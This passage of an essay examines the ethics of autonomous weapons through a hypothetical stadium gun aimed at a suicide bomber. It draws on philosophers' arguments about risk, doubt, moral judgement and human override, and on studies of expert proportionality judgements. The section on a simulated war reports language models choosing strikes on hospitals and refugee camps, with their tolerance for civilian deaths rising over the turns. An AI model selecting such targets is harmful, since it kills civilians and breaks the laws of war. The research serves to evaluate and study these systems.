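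Whether a policy is fair also depends on who bears the risk. A country that sends robots to war protects its own soldiers, but may do so by putting foreign civilians in more danger. To examine this, Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each have a one in 500,000 chance of dying. They add two policies of their own.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
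|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they would be if nobody had done anything. That is hard to justify to them by pointing out how much safer everyone else is. Policy G is unequal too, but it makes everyone safer. H would be fairer than G, but Simpson and Müller think nothing like H is available in war, because soldiers who stay at home while robots fight face no risk.

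They argue that using robots can be like policy G if foreign civilians face less risk of wrongful death than they would from an all-human army, and if designers make that risk as low as technology allows. They call for regulation rather than a ban. They concede that the law might reasonably be stricter than morality, because holding someone liable for every mistake would encourage manufacturers to be careful.

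On average, the gun in the 10,000-match policy makes spectators safer. Without it, the bomb kills 50 of 500 million visitors, or one in 10 million. With it, the expected number of deaths is 13, or about one in 38 million. Of these 13, five are people the bomb kills because the shot fails, five are people the gun wrongly selects, and three are bystanders. A spectator who knew nothing about herself would have good reason to want the gun.

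But people know things about themselves that affect their risk. Suppose one visitor in 1,000 has a medical pump under his coat, and all five false alarms fall on this group. Each visitor with a pump then has a one in 100,000 chance per visit of the gun shooting him by mistake, which is 100 times his risk from the bomb without the gun. For these people the gun is like policy F, so they have a strong complaint by Simpson and Müller's own argument.

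The organisers could not satisfy every group, because with enough data someone could always find a combination of clothes and habits that made a person less safe. But they should at least check groups that they can identify beforehand and whose members cannot reasonably avoid the danger. People who wear pumps are one such group, because they may need them to stay alive, whereas someone with a heated jacket can leave it at home.

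The comparison with a human army also assumes that a war will happen either way, but Simpson and Müller acknowledge that robots might make governments too willing to fight. If robots halved the risk to civilians in each war but tripled the number of wars, civilians would be worse off. A country at peace has no soldiers shooting people at football grounds, so showing that a stadium gun would kill fewer innocent people than soldiers would does little to justify it.

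### How doubt changes the wrong

The view that only a catastrophe can justify intentionally killing an innocent person faces a problem when nobody can be certain who is innocent. Lazar credits Frank Jackson and Michael Smith with an important version of it. If such killings are so terrible, how can it be permissible to run even a small risk of committing one to save a single life? The problem is worse in war, where soldiers can be sure that some of the people they target will not be liable. Taken strictly, the view seems to lead to pacifism.

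One option is to allow a shot when the chance of killing an innocent person is no higher than some fixed level, such as 1 per cent. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks where such a level could come from and why it should have one value rather than another. A fixed level also gives inconsistent results over many shots. If a gun fires 100 shots, each with a 1 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, there is about a 63 per cent chance that it will kill at least one. The limit allows each shot, but would forbid the 100 shots if applied to the whole series.

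Lazar's solution is that some mistaken killings are worse than others. He imagines a demolition worker, Allie, who hears on the radio that a sniper is firing from the building she is about to destroy. Through a telescope she sees a man with what looks like a rifle. She is 99 per cent sure he is the sniper, so she blows up the building, but he was holding a camera with a long lens. In a second version she has no telescope, the radio report does not include the sniper's location, and she thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the man is the sniper. She kills an innocent man in both versions, but Lazar thinks she wrongs him more seriously in the second.

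Lazar gives two reasons. Killing someone who is probably innocent shows less respect for his life, and it makes him less secure because his survival depends more on luck. Lazar argues that both are features of what Allie does to the man, so the greater risk is not just a reason to blame her more.

A sceptic can compare this to Russian roulette. If Allie fires a revolver at someone and kills him, the sceptic can say, as Derek Parfit thought, that it doesn't matter how many chambers were loaded. Lazar replies that if the victim had survived, he would clearly have had a stronger complaint about three bullets than about one, and being killed should not take that complaint away. This is persuasive, but the difference seems small compared with the death.

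He illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Killing someone who is certainly innocent has a badness of 100, and the badness of killing an innocent person falls steadily towards 50 as the evidence that the person is liable approaches certainty. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the target is innocent, a mistake has a badness of 75, and the killing has an expected badness of 37.5. Without the discount, the expected badness would be 50. A goal worth 40 would therefore justify the killing only with the discount.

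The same discount lowers the bar for the stadium gun from 55 to about 49 per cent if *v* is 50 for a man who is certainly innocent and falls towards 25 as the evidence against him grows. The discount helps with Jackson and Smith's problem and is a reason to be more willing to shoot on good evidence, but it is not a reason to accept a scanner alert that is nearly always wrong.

Lazar's point about security applies well to a machine. People have to infer what evidence a human marksman would act on, but an autonomous gun's threshold for firing is written into its program, and everyone who walks through the gates depends on luck to stay below it.

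The argument from respect is harder to apply, because it depends on what the killer sincerely believes, and a gun has no beliefs or attitudes. The relevant beliefs must be those of the people who installed it. If they sincerely but foolishly think the gun is 99 per cent accurate, then on Lazar's account their mistaken killings are less seriously wrong than if they had known how accurate it was. That might be fair to Allie with her telescope, but it is too generous to people who had time to test the gun.

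A deontologist can still use a formula for such decisions. Lazar explains in *Duty and Doubt* that the numbers in decision theory can represent how strongly all our moral reasons support an outcome, including reasons against violating rights. He adds that if nobody develops a decision theory of this kind, "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists". But he thinks deontologists must reject the most common argument for maximising expected value, that it leads to better results in the long run. A man shot by mistake still has a complaint, even if the gun gets good results at other matches.

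Another argument, from Graham Oddie and Peter Milne, assumes that an extra percentage point of probability always matters equally, whether it raises the chance of an outcome from 10 to 11 per cent or from 90 to 91. Anyone who wants a fixed minimum for *p* must reject this assumption. If the gun may not shoot a man who is more likely than not to be innocent, however large the bomb, then the percentage point that takes *p* past 50 per cent matters far more than the one before it.

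## Can a machine make a morally informed judgement?

A program could apply any of these formulas correctly without understanding why it would be bad to kill the woman beside the bomber. Some philosophers think that nobody should make such a decision without that understanding, and that machines cannot have it. Others think this understanding hardly matters, as long as the machine kills fewer innocent people than a person would.

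### What the requirement asks for

To make a morally informed judgement, an agent has to understand the moral reasons and respond to them in the particular case. Suppose two marksmen have the bomber in their sights and both hold their fire. One has noticed a child behind the bomber and is afraid of hitting her. The other has the sun in his eyes. Both may have done the right thing, but only the first did it because of the child.

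To make a morally informed decision about bystanders, an agent must know more than how many people are in danger. It must understand that each of them has a claim not to be killed, whatever the attacker next to them has done. It must also recognise which facts about this queue bear on that claim, such as whether the shot would protect the same people it endangers. Finally, the claim must affect what the agent does. A marksman who could speak eloquently about the value of life but fired whenever he was told to would not meet this last condition.

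A morally informed judgement can still be wrong. The soldiers in Gibraltar knew how serious killing is, and they shot three people who had no detonator. Miller (2025) therefore asks for judgements that are reasonably reliable as well as morally informed.

### Miller on moral reasons and their stand-ins

Miller thinks machines can't meet the requirement. In his view, AI systems are not conscious, do not care about anyone, and cannot recognise properties such as innocence. They can at best follow physical signs that stand in for moral properties. His example is a weapon that shoots only at two-legged figures who carry weapons, wear light blue uniforms and are not close to other two-legged figures. That rule might spare most civilians in one war but fail in another where farmers carry rifles.

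Miller argues that a weapon that learns from experience still has this problem, because it only gets better at following the physical signs it relies on. He expects that no such signs will ever match moral properties reliably, because moral properties cannot be reduced to physical ones. That inference is doubtful, since software can often detect sarcasm even though nobody can define it by the shapes of letters on a page. His more modest claim, that nobody has yet found reliable signs of innocence, is easier to accept.

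Proportionality is especially hard to turn into signs a machine can detect, because it depends partly on why winning a particular battle matters. Miller says that Israeli forces in Gaza seem to have used AI targeting systems with a crude and very permissive numerical version of proportionality, which could put tens of civilians at extreme risk to target one suspected terrorist. If he is right, those systems applied a moral view that a few people had chosen.

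### Why he accepts some supervised weapons

Miller classifies weapons by what people can do once the weapon is active. A human is "in the loop" if a person must decide on each attack, "on the loop" if the weapon can attack by itself but a person can override it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can override it. Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can override, because he thinks only people can understand and comply with moral principles as moral principles. He also finds it hard to see why anyone would build such a weapon when they could add a way to stop it.

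The stadium gun would count as "on the loop" if a guard had a stop button, even though no guard reviews the targets it selects. In his policy note, Miller says that the operator must be able to shut such a weapon down or take control of it, and that shutting it down must leave its users no worse off than if they had never activated it. The organisers could easily break this last condition by sending half the guards home because they had the gun. Switching it off during a match would then leave the crowd less safe than if they had never installed it.

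If the supervisor has the time and information to judge each shot, Miller sees no objection in principle to using the weapon in war. He also accepts a supervised weapon that defends a warship against a large squadron of aircraft. Nobody could judge each aircraft separately, but no civilians are nearby, so he thinks it is enough that someone can override the defence as a whole. The weapon might still shoot down an ally's aircraft by mistake.

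Miller's hardest case is close to the one at the gates. A single attacker, such as a suicide bomber on his way to devastate a city, is near civilians, and only the machine is fast enough to stop him. Someone could press a stop button but would not have time to make an informed decision about whether to do so. Miller says that a morally informed judgement is still required, because the shot is likely to harm bystanders. But if the weapon has selected the right person, which he considers unlikely, not firing would lead to massive harm. He calls this an acute dilemma whose answer may vary between military settings, and he allows that using the weapon could be justified.

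This permission applies only in war. Miller also discusses targeted killings in lawless regions outside war, with a person deciding on every shot. Even there, he says, the justification might depend partly on being certain of the target and having no innocent civilians nearby. In the stadium, the target is not certain and civilians are nearby.

Miller's use of the word "unlikely" also raises a problem. If the selection is probably wrong, the weapon would probably kill an innocent person, so anyone who thinks a weapon should never shoot someone who is probably innocent must reject Miller's permission in the case he describes.

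### Can people reduce moral judgement to rules?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for objections that better sensors and software could never remove. They published two of them in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), the philosopher John Danaher sets out the first objection as a short argument:

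1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement can be codified, meaning reduced to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement cannot be codified.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

To turn this into an objection to weapons, they also need the premise that whoever decides to kill in war must exercise moral judgement.

Support for the second premise comes from philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however carefully someone writes a moral code, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement relies on general principles at all. Even John Stuart Mill, who believed in a general principle, thought that every rule of conduct would have exceptions.

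Suppose, for example, that the designers program the gun at the gates to hold its fire whenever someone is touching the bomber. The rule protects a steward who has grabbed the bomber's arms, but the bomber can also protect himself by taking a stranger's hand. If the designers add an exception for people the bomber has grabbed, the gun has to detect who grabbed whom, and a father pulling his daughter away from the bomber may look like part of the struggle.

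Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish empirical, practical and moral mistakes. A gun that identifies a medical pump as a bomb makes an empirical mistake, and one that makes the right choice but fires too late makes a practical mistake. A moral mistake means having the facts right but judging them wrongly, for example by treating a bystander's death as unimportant. They accept that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people, but think machines would still make moral ones.

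Danaher doubts the first premise. With machine learning, programmers do not have to write down moral principles, because the machine can infer its own from many examples. He adds that someone might one day copy a human brain in a computer. He also distrusts claims about what AI can never do, because people tend to disprove them.

The argument also uses "codified" in two senses. It can mean that people could write the principles down, or that a computer could run some procedure that gives the right answers. McDowell's point supports the second premise only if "codified" means that people could write the principles down, but a machine needs only a procedure it can run. Software can recognise faces, for example, although few people could write down rules for recognising a friend's face.

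The objection still creates difficulties for designers in practice. If they write the rules, the gun will make mistakes in cases they did not foresee. If they train it on examples, people have to label the harm in each one as excessive or not, and they will disagree.

### Acting for the right reasons

For their second objection, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser suppose that the machine makes moral decisions as well as a person does. They argue that whoever decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons. A machine cannot do this, because treating something as a reason requires an attitude such as a belief, and machines have no such attitudes. They conclude that there is something morally wrong with letting a machine decide, even when it shoots the right person.

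The first of these premises comes from an old requirement that a country going to war must have the right intention. In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) points out that Purves and his colleagues go beyond traditional just war theory by applying this requirement to every act of every soldier, though they can cite philosophers such as Thomas Nagel in support.

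Purves and his colleagues illustrate their argument with a sociopathic soldier who joins an army fighting a just war. He gets no pleasure from hurting people, but he never sees the fact that an action would hurt someone as a reason not to do it. He obeys the rules of distinction and proportionality, perhaps because he loves following orders. They think that anyone who objects to sending this man to war should also object to autonomous weapons.

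Most people would be uneasy about a soldier who obeys the rules without caring about anyone, but that may be because they fear he might behave terribly when his orders change or don't cover the situation. If they could be sure that he would always kill fewer innocent people than other soldiers, they would be much less uneasy. A civilian standing beside the bomber would have reason to prefer him to a kind soldier with worse aim.

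Purves and his colleagues also accept an odd consequence of their view. Their objection applies to a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians but not to an ordinary landmine, because only the first selects whom to kill. Adding a sensor that prevents the mine from killing children would therefore create a new moral objection, though they say the sensor's benefits must be weighed against that objection.

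### Can saving lives outweigh these objections?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think there is always a strong reason against letting machines decide whom to kill, but they do not argue for an absolute ban. They think other reasons could outweigh this one, for example if machines made significantly fewer mistakes than human soldiers. They also grant that a similar reply to their argument about rules has some force.

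In Danaher's illustration of that reply, a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and makes factual mistakes, while a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons does so only 5 per cent of the time. If each attacked 100 targets, choosing the soldier would mean 15 more wrong targets. It would be very hard to justify this to those 15 people by saying that the soldier understood why killing them was bad.

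Suppose the man at the stadium is certainly a bomber, nobody else can stop him, and shooting him is expected to save 40 lives. The gun's inability to act for moral reasons would then be a poor reason to let the bomb go off. But the case for the gun is weaker if we consider the policy of running it for 10,000 matches with one bomber among the visitors. That policy saves 45 lives on average and kills about eight innocent people, a net gain of 37. If guards alone would stop that bomber 70 per cent of the time without killing anyone, they would save 35. The gun's advantage would be only two lives, so even a fairly weak moral objection to machine killing could outweigh it.

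### Is one attacker a simpler case?

The requirement may matter less when there is only one attacker. A commander in a battle may have to consider thousands of people and months of strategy, while the gun's task involves one man, one bullet and perhaps a dozen people nearby. Miller's point that proportionality depends on why a battle matters also has less force here, because nearly everyone agrees that stopping a bomb in a crowd matters. If the bomber is two seconds from pressing the switch, no person could think the decision through anyway.

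Miller's own examples suggest that the need for separate judgements depends on whether civilians are nearby rather than on the number of attackers. He drops the requirement when a whole squadron attacks a ship, but keeps it for a single bomber because there are civilians around him. A lone attacker in a crowd is also harder to find than a squadron over the sea, since almost everyone in the crowd is innocent.

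Events in the queue may still need interpretation after the weapon has located the suspect. Suppose a man in a yellow jacket throws his arms around the suspect. He could be a steward who has just prevented the attack, in which case the shot may be unnecessary. He could also be a friend saying hello, which is some evidence that the suspect is an ordinary fan, or an accomplice trying to block the shot. The cameras might record almost the same movements in each case. In another case, a bomber might hear a guard call his name and slowly take his hand off the switch. A marksman who understands that shooting is meant to save people can see that he may no longer need to shoot, even if nobody told him what to do in that situation.

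The lack of time is a good reason to accept a worse decision when the alternative is disaster, but it does not make the machine's decision morally informed. The organisers may also be responsible for the lack of time, for instance if they searched nobody before the turnstiles.

The requirement becomes less demanding when there is less to interpret. If the device is clearly visible, the man's thumb is moving towards the switch and nobody is close enough to reach him, nearly everyone who understood the moral reasons would agree on whether to shoot, and a program following a simple rule would make the same choice. Most of the men the gun might select would not be such clear cases.

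### Which human is the machine replacing?

Critics of autonomous weapons often quote Christof Heyns, who wrote that a human should decide afresh each time whether to use force. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that these critics imagine a soldier who sees the world accurately, thinks rationally, controls his fear and anger, and reliably does what he intends. Decades of psychological research show that real people are not like this, especially in combat. Heller expects machines to eventually comply with the laws of war better than human soldiers ever have.

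Ronald Arkin asks only that robots do better than the average soldier, and *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* recounts the evidence behind his low opinion of the average soldier's conduct. A 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq found large numbers of war crimes that soldiers admitted to, crimes that soldiers saw but did not report, and soldiers who said they did not know what a war crime was. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, sets the bar slightly lower and asks that the machines match the average performance of weapons that people operate.

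Heller's point applies to the police who shot Jean Charles de Menezes. They had all the moral capacities that philosophers ask for, and they still killed him. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) applies the same thought to the argument about right reasons. That argument favours human troops only if the troops are ideal, and the aim of preserving life may favour the machines.

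The capacity for moral judgement can be worth having even if people often fail to use it. A frightened guard may shoot a man with a medical pump, or he may notice the tube, hesitate and shout a question. A gun that cannot hesitate in this way might make fewer mistakes overall and still kill people whom almost any guard would have spared. Average error rates alone do not show how often this happens, so a fair comparison would also look at which people guards and guns each get wrong.

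Heller also denies that weapons decide anything. They carry out targeting rules that people programmed, so when one kills, a person has already decided to kill. This is a good reply to anyone who pictures the gun as a soldier, but it does not show that anyone made a morally informed judgement about the woman beside the bomber. The people who wrote the rules had never seen her or the queue, and whether they could judge her case in advance is a separate question.

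### Driverless cars

Many people look forward to driverless cars, which can also kill people without acting for moral reasons. Dombrovszki calls it an unjustified double standard to accept these cars but reject autonomous weapons on that ground. He doubts that driving through a city, with its unwritten rules, road works and police hand signals, is any easier for a machine than telling a uniformed soldier from a civilian. People tolerate the risks of driverless cars because they expect a benefit, since human error causes more than 90 per cent of accidents. He thinks they should consider the benefits of autonomous weapons in the same way, but admits that whether either technology will save lives is an empirical question.

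The comparison with self-driving cars does count against the view that no machine may ever make a choice that affects who lives. If a car's brakes fail and it has to swerve towards one person or another, it chooses for no better reasons than the gun does. But a car, whose purpose is to transport people, makes such a choice only in rare accidents, while the stadium gun makes one whenever it fires. A pedestrian can also expect the car to be built to avoid hitting her, while a man whom the gun has selected by mistake can't expect it to avoid hitting him.

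Dombrovszki's claim about recognition also fits the stadium case badly. He argues that everyone in war has an interest in a clear difference between soldiers and civilians, but a bomber dressed as a fan depends on looking like a civilian. He also calls proportionality a "computational task", which is right for predicting the harm from a bullet but leaves out deciding whether that harm is excessive.

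### Respect for the people in front of the gun

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to autonomous weapons for a reason that would apply even if they made few mistakes. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he argues that they are evil in themselves because they violate a requirement to respect the humanity of our enemies. He still thinks the case for allowing them in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. He provisionally concludes that using them against infantry or insurgents in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future, but that the usual criticisms do not show that they are incapable of distinction in every setting.

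On this kind of view, respect means that whoever decides to kill the target recognises him as a human being, and a machine cannot do that. Jenkins and Purves replied that the same argument would condemn artillery and cruise missiles, whose users may know nothing about the individuals they kill. In his rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow explains that he does not rest his case on mistakes because a weapon's failures in one place do not make it evil everywhere. Even landmines can comply with the principle of distinction if soldiers put them behind marked fences.

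The reply about artillery is hard to rebut without condemning much of modern war. Heller adds that objections like Sparrow's rely on an outdated picture of war in which most killing is face to face. At a football ground, though, guards normally meet people face to face, so it is realistic to expect someone to look at a man before killing him.

The argument is also about respect for enemies, and applies less to bystanders. In one version, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who understand the value of human life. The woman in the queue has not given up that right to anyone, so this version cannot explain what would be wrong with killing her. People can show respect for her by testing the gun properly and refusing to use it when the danger to her is too great. Respect better explains the complaint of the man selected by mistake. A guard would at least have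 looked at him before shooting, and might have seen the mistake.

### Language models that discuss moral reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser relied partly on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that no list of instructions could reproduce the unspoken knowledge people use to make decisions. Language models give reason to doubt this argument. Their developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, including moral arguments, without first writing down a complete moral code. If someone describes the stadium to a language model, it can point out that the woman has done nothing to lose her right to live, ask whether the guards could grab the man, and change its advice if told that a child is behind him.

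This makes it much harder to claim that a machine can deal with moral reasons only if people write the rules for it. Whether the model judges well still has to be tested, and this barely affects the argument about right reasons. Miller could say that the model has learned which words usually go with "innocent", so it is using those word associations as a proxy for innocence, just as another system might use uniforms.

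A model's explanation may have little to do with its decision. It might recommend holding fire because a child is nearby, or it might do so for another reason and mention the child because people usually would. Testers could check this by changing one fact at a time. The recommendation should change if they add a child behind the bomber, but not if they change the colour of his scarf. A model that passed many such tests would, as far as anyone could observe, meet the condition that the bystander's claim affects the decision. The tests could not settle whether the model understood that claim if understanding requires consciousness or caring about someone.

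Whether the model responds to her presence should matter more to the woman in the queue than whether it is conscious. But a model connected to the gun would depend on other software's description of the scene. If that software labels a medical pump as a "device with wires", the model may mistake it for a bomb, even if its reasoning is careful.

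## How people and machines do when tested

Testing whether a machine weighs harm to bystanders as well as a person does requires knowing how well people do it. Researchers have asked officers, lawyers and philosophers how many civilian deaths are permissible in an attack, and the answers vary so widely that a machine could use almost any limit and still match some of them.

### How many deaths experts would accept

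In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how reliably people apply the proportionality requirement. Three of them, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), describe the experiment in more detail in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*. The researchers questioned 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 other Americans.

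Each participant read about two attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. The descriptions ruled out any less harmful way of gaining the same advantage, so participants did not have to judge whether the attacks were necessary. People who accepted the target as legitimate could answer that the attack must not kill any civilians, that it could kill almost any number, or that it could kill up to a number they wrote in. They could also say they had no reasoned answer.

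Academics and officers usually wrote a number, while the public split fairly evenly between the three answers. The table shows the median number for each group, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| Group | Deaths allowed for the headquarters | Deaths allowed for the air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
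| Public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

Even in the middle half of the answers, some academics allowed ten times as many deaths for the headquarters as others did. A few very large answers raised the officers' average for the air base above 30,000 deaths.

The experts seemed to understand the principle. On average, individual academics and officers allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, which makes sense if the headquarters is worth more. The public did not reliably do so. But the experts disagreed on the numbers, and neither academic field nor combat experience explained why. Nationality explained a little, because American experts gave higher numbers and disagreed more among themselves. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that the team had hoped experts would help them find the right number, "but they couldn't".

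The researchers also tested whether irrelevant factors influenced people's answers. Some participants first had to say whether an attack that killed 30 civilians was permissible. Seeing that figure affected the limits that academics and the public later gave, and the academics' answers also depended on which target came first. The researchers found no such effects among the officers.

Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who commented on the results, thinks people disagreed partly because they had different ideas of how much military advantage each attack would bring. He suggests expressing the advantage in lives saved where possible, since that is easier to compare with lives lost. If he is right, experts might agree more about the stadium, where the benefit is already measured in lives.

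Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar, objects that proportionality was never meant to produce a number. In his view, it protects civilians mainly by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings where they can and investigate afterwards. These duties matter, but someone still has to weigh the harm that remains after every precaution.

### What the disagreement means for machines

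A limit of 50 civilian deaths in an attack on the headquarters is within the middle half of both the academics' and the officers' answers, and so is a limit of 200. Two machines could therefore both pass a test of whether they weigh civilian deaths like experts, even if one allows four times as many deaths as the other.

This weakens the proposal that a machine need only do as well as the average soldier. The proposal still works for aiming or for telling a bomb from a medical pump, because testers can find out who was right. But soldiers disagree about how many deaths are excessive, and averaging their answers only hides that disagreement. The experiment supports Heller's complaint that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier, but it gives no reason to think a machine would find a better number.

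A program could easily be more consistent than people. One that always answered 100 would give the same answer whatever the earlier questions or the order of the targets, but 100 might still be wrong. Statman and colleagues similarly point out that experts could all agree on a mistake.

*In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up to the experiment, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It suggests applying virtue ethics to the principle, which means asking how a person of good character would act. That might help in training officers, but a programmer would still need to know what such a person would do when ten bystanders were in danger.

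The disagreement is also smaller in extreme cases. Statman and colleagues think experts can reliably recognise when harm is plainly excessive and when it is very small compared with the benefit. A shot expected to kill 0.45 bystanders and save 40 people probably belongs in the second group.

The experiment covers only part of the decision at the gates. Participants answered a questionnaire rather than deciding under fire. They knew what the target was and set a limit on deaths without estimating how likely those deaths were, so they could disagree only about the target's value and how many deaths it justified. A real marksman could also be wrong about what the target is or how likely the deaths are.

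### A targeted killing near bystanders

An earlier experiment comes closer to the case of one attacker. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), 331 Israeli legal experts, about half of them master's students in law, each judged one of 16 versions of a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. The versions differed in what the killing would achieve and how much it would endanger other people.

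The experts paid attention to bystanders. They were 23.7 percentage points more likely to call the plan proportionate when the target's car was outside a city rather than in it. They were also 20 points more likely to do so when the purpose was to prevent an attack rather than punish a past one. Adding that the attack to be prevented would be severe lowered the chance by 1.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

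This is surprising, because the harm a killing prevents is half of what proportionality is supposed to weigh. The researchers warn that the wording may have been ineffective or the sample too small. If the result is real, the experts cared whether the killing would prevent an attack but not how bad that attack would be. A marksman who thought this way would accept the same danger to the queue whether the bomb would kill five people or 500.

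The experts' judgements also varied with their political views on the Arab-Israeli conflict. Hawks and doves showed no sign of processing the facts differently, which suggests that they started with different opinions of targeted killing and adjusted them in similar ways. If a developer trained a machine on such judgements, the machine's limit on collateral harm would depend partly on the politics of the people the developer hired.

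### Language models in a simulated war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, chose targets in a simulated air war. In each simulation, copies of one model ran six countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country chose three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Each model went through 30 simulations, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

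Drinkall measured legal risk by counting two kinds of strike. Strikes on civilian targets, such as hospitals or refugee camps, break the principle of distinction. Strikes on "dual-use" targets, such as railway stations and power plants that serve both civilians and armies, can be lawful but require a careful judgement about proportionality.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
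|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 chose significantly more civilian strikes than Gemini-2.5. GPT-4o's average was not clearly different from either, though each model was tested in only 30 simulations. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes.

Six countries each taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices. Random picks from the list would include about 42 civilian strikes, so even LLaMA-3.1 mostly avoided them. But avoiding most civilian strikes does not excuse the rest, just as an army that bombs one hospital is not excused by having spared others.

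Drinkall measured how much civilian harm the models tolerated by giving each civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, based on the average of three real attacks. These ranged from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The strikes LLaMA-3.1 chose averaged 28.4 expected deaths, and those Gemini-2.5 chose averaged 17.6. The average for all three models together rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

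These lower averages are not comparable with the officers' median of 50 deaths. The officers gave the most deaths they would accept for one valuable military target, and no such maximum is available for the models. A model that destroyed many bridges would get a low average even if the bridges hardly mattered. No people played the simulation, so it cannot show whether officers would have chosen fewer civilian targets.

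Drinkall also acknowledges that offering so many kinds of strike may have encouraged the models to be aggressive. All three models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how newer ones would behave. His more general conclusion, that an army choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept, is more likely to remain true.

### Why a campaign is different from one shot

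The target list in the simulation identified which target was a refugee camp, so the models did not have to work out what they were attacking. Their scores do not measure whether a model could find a bomber in a crowd.

Part of the rise in civilian harm may have come from the simulated countries, run by six copies of a model, provoking one another over many turns. That would not happen in a single decision about one man. But a model that avoided hospitals might have done so because it had 29 other options, whereas at the gates the only choices may be to endanger the woman in the queue or let the bomb go off.

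The simulation assigned a fixed number of deaths to each kind of target, regardless of the time of day or the number of people nearby. A decision about one shot depends on those details. Moving a child two steps to the left might also change the right answer, and the simulation could not test whether a model would adjust its decision.

Drinkall mentions a different test, in which Mavi and colleagues gave language models unlawful orders and recorded whether they refused. This is more like a single decision, but an obviously unlawful order is easier to judge than an order to stop a bomber in a queue. Whether that order is lawful depends on how good the evidence is and who is standing behind him.

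The models also gave written reasons, but Drinkall left analysis of these for later research, so the scores do not show why a model spared a hospital.

### What the public accepts and whom it blames

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) reports three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would put a child's life at risk. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system had to decide whether to launch or cancel the strike. Malle and Scheutz reviewed research of this kind in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021) and concluded that many people are willing to judge a machine's decisions morally. People applied the same norms to humans and machines when researchers asked what each should do.

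People may still dislike leaving the decision to a machine. *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* describes nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and the military. Participants objected to machines making moral decisions even when the results were good, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel.

In *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked a sample of Americans to judge a military strike that killed civilians, and varied how autonomous the weapon was. The more autonomous the weapon was, the less people approved of the strike and the less ethical they thought it was. But the weapon's autonomy did not change how much they blamed the commanders and operators.

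The same researchers then tested whether the risk of hitting the wrong target mattered. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!* reports that people were at first averse to the autonomous weapon but quickly came to prefer it when they read that it was less likely than a human-operated one to misidentify its target. Mentioning command responsibility or the indignity of being killed by a machine had little effect.

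This could be reconciled with the finding that people object to machines even when the results are good. Readers can't tell from a good result in one story whether the machine makes fewer mistakes in general. People might also dislike a machine's decision and still choose the machine as the safer option, much as a nervous flyer may choose a flight over a long drive.

In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues later repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of misidentification had similar effects in all four countries, although support was higher overall in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

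None of this settles whether a strike is permissible, because people can reasonably blame someone for a permissible act done for bad reasons, or excuse someone who did wrong because of false information. Luck may also influence whom they blame. If the organisers installed an untested gun and its only shot stopped a real bomber, few people would blame them, although installing it was reckless. If a well-tested gun killed a bystander while saving 40 people, her family might blame the organisers even if the shot was justified.

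The steady level of blame in the 2022 experiment suggests that commanders should not expect the public to excuse them because a machine chose the target, though it does not show that commanders are equally guilty whatever weapon they use.

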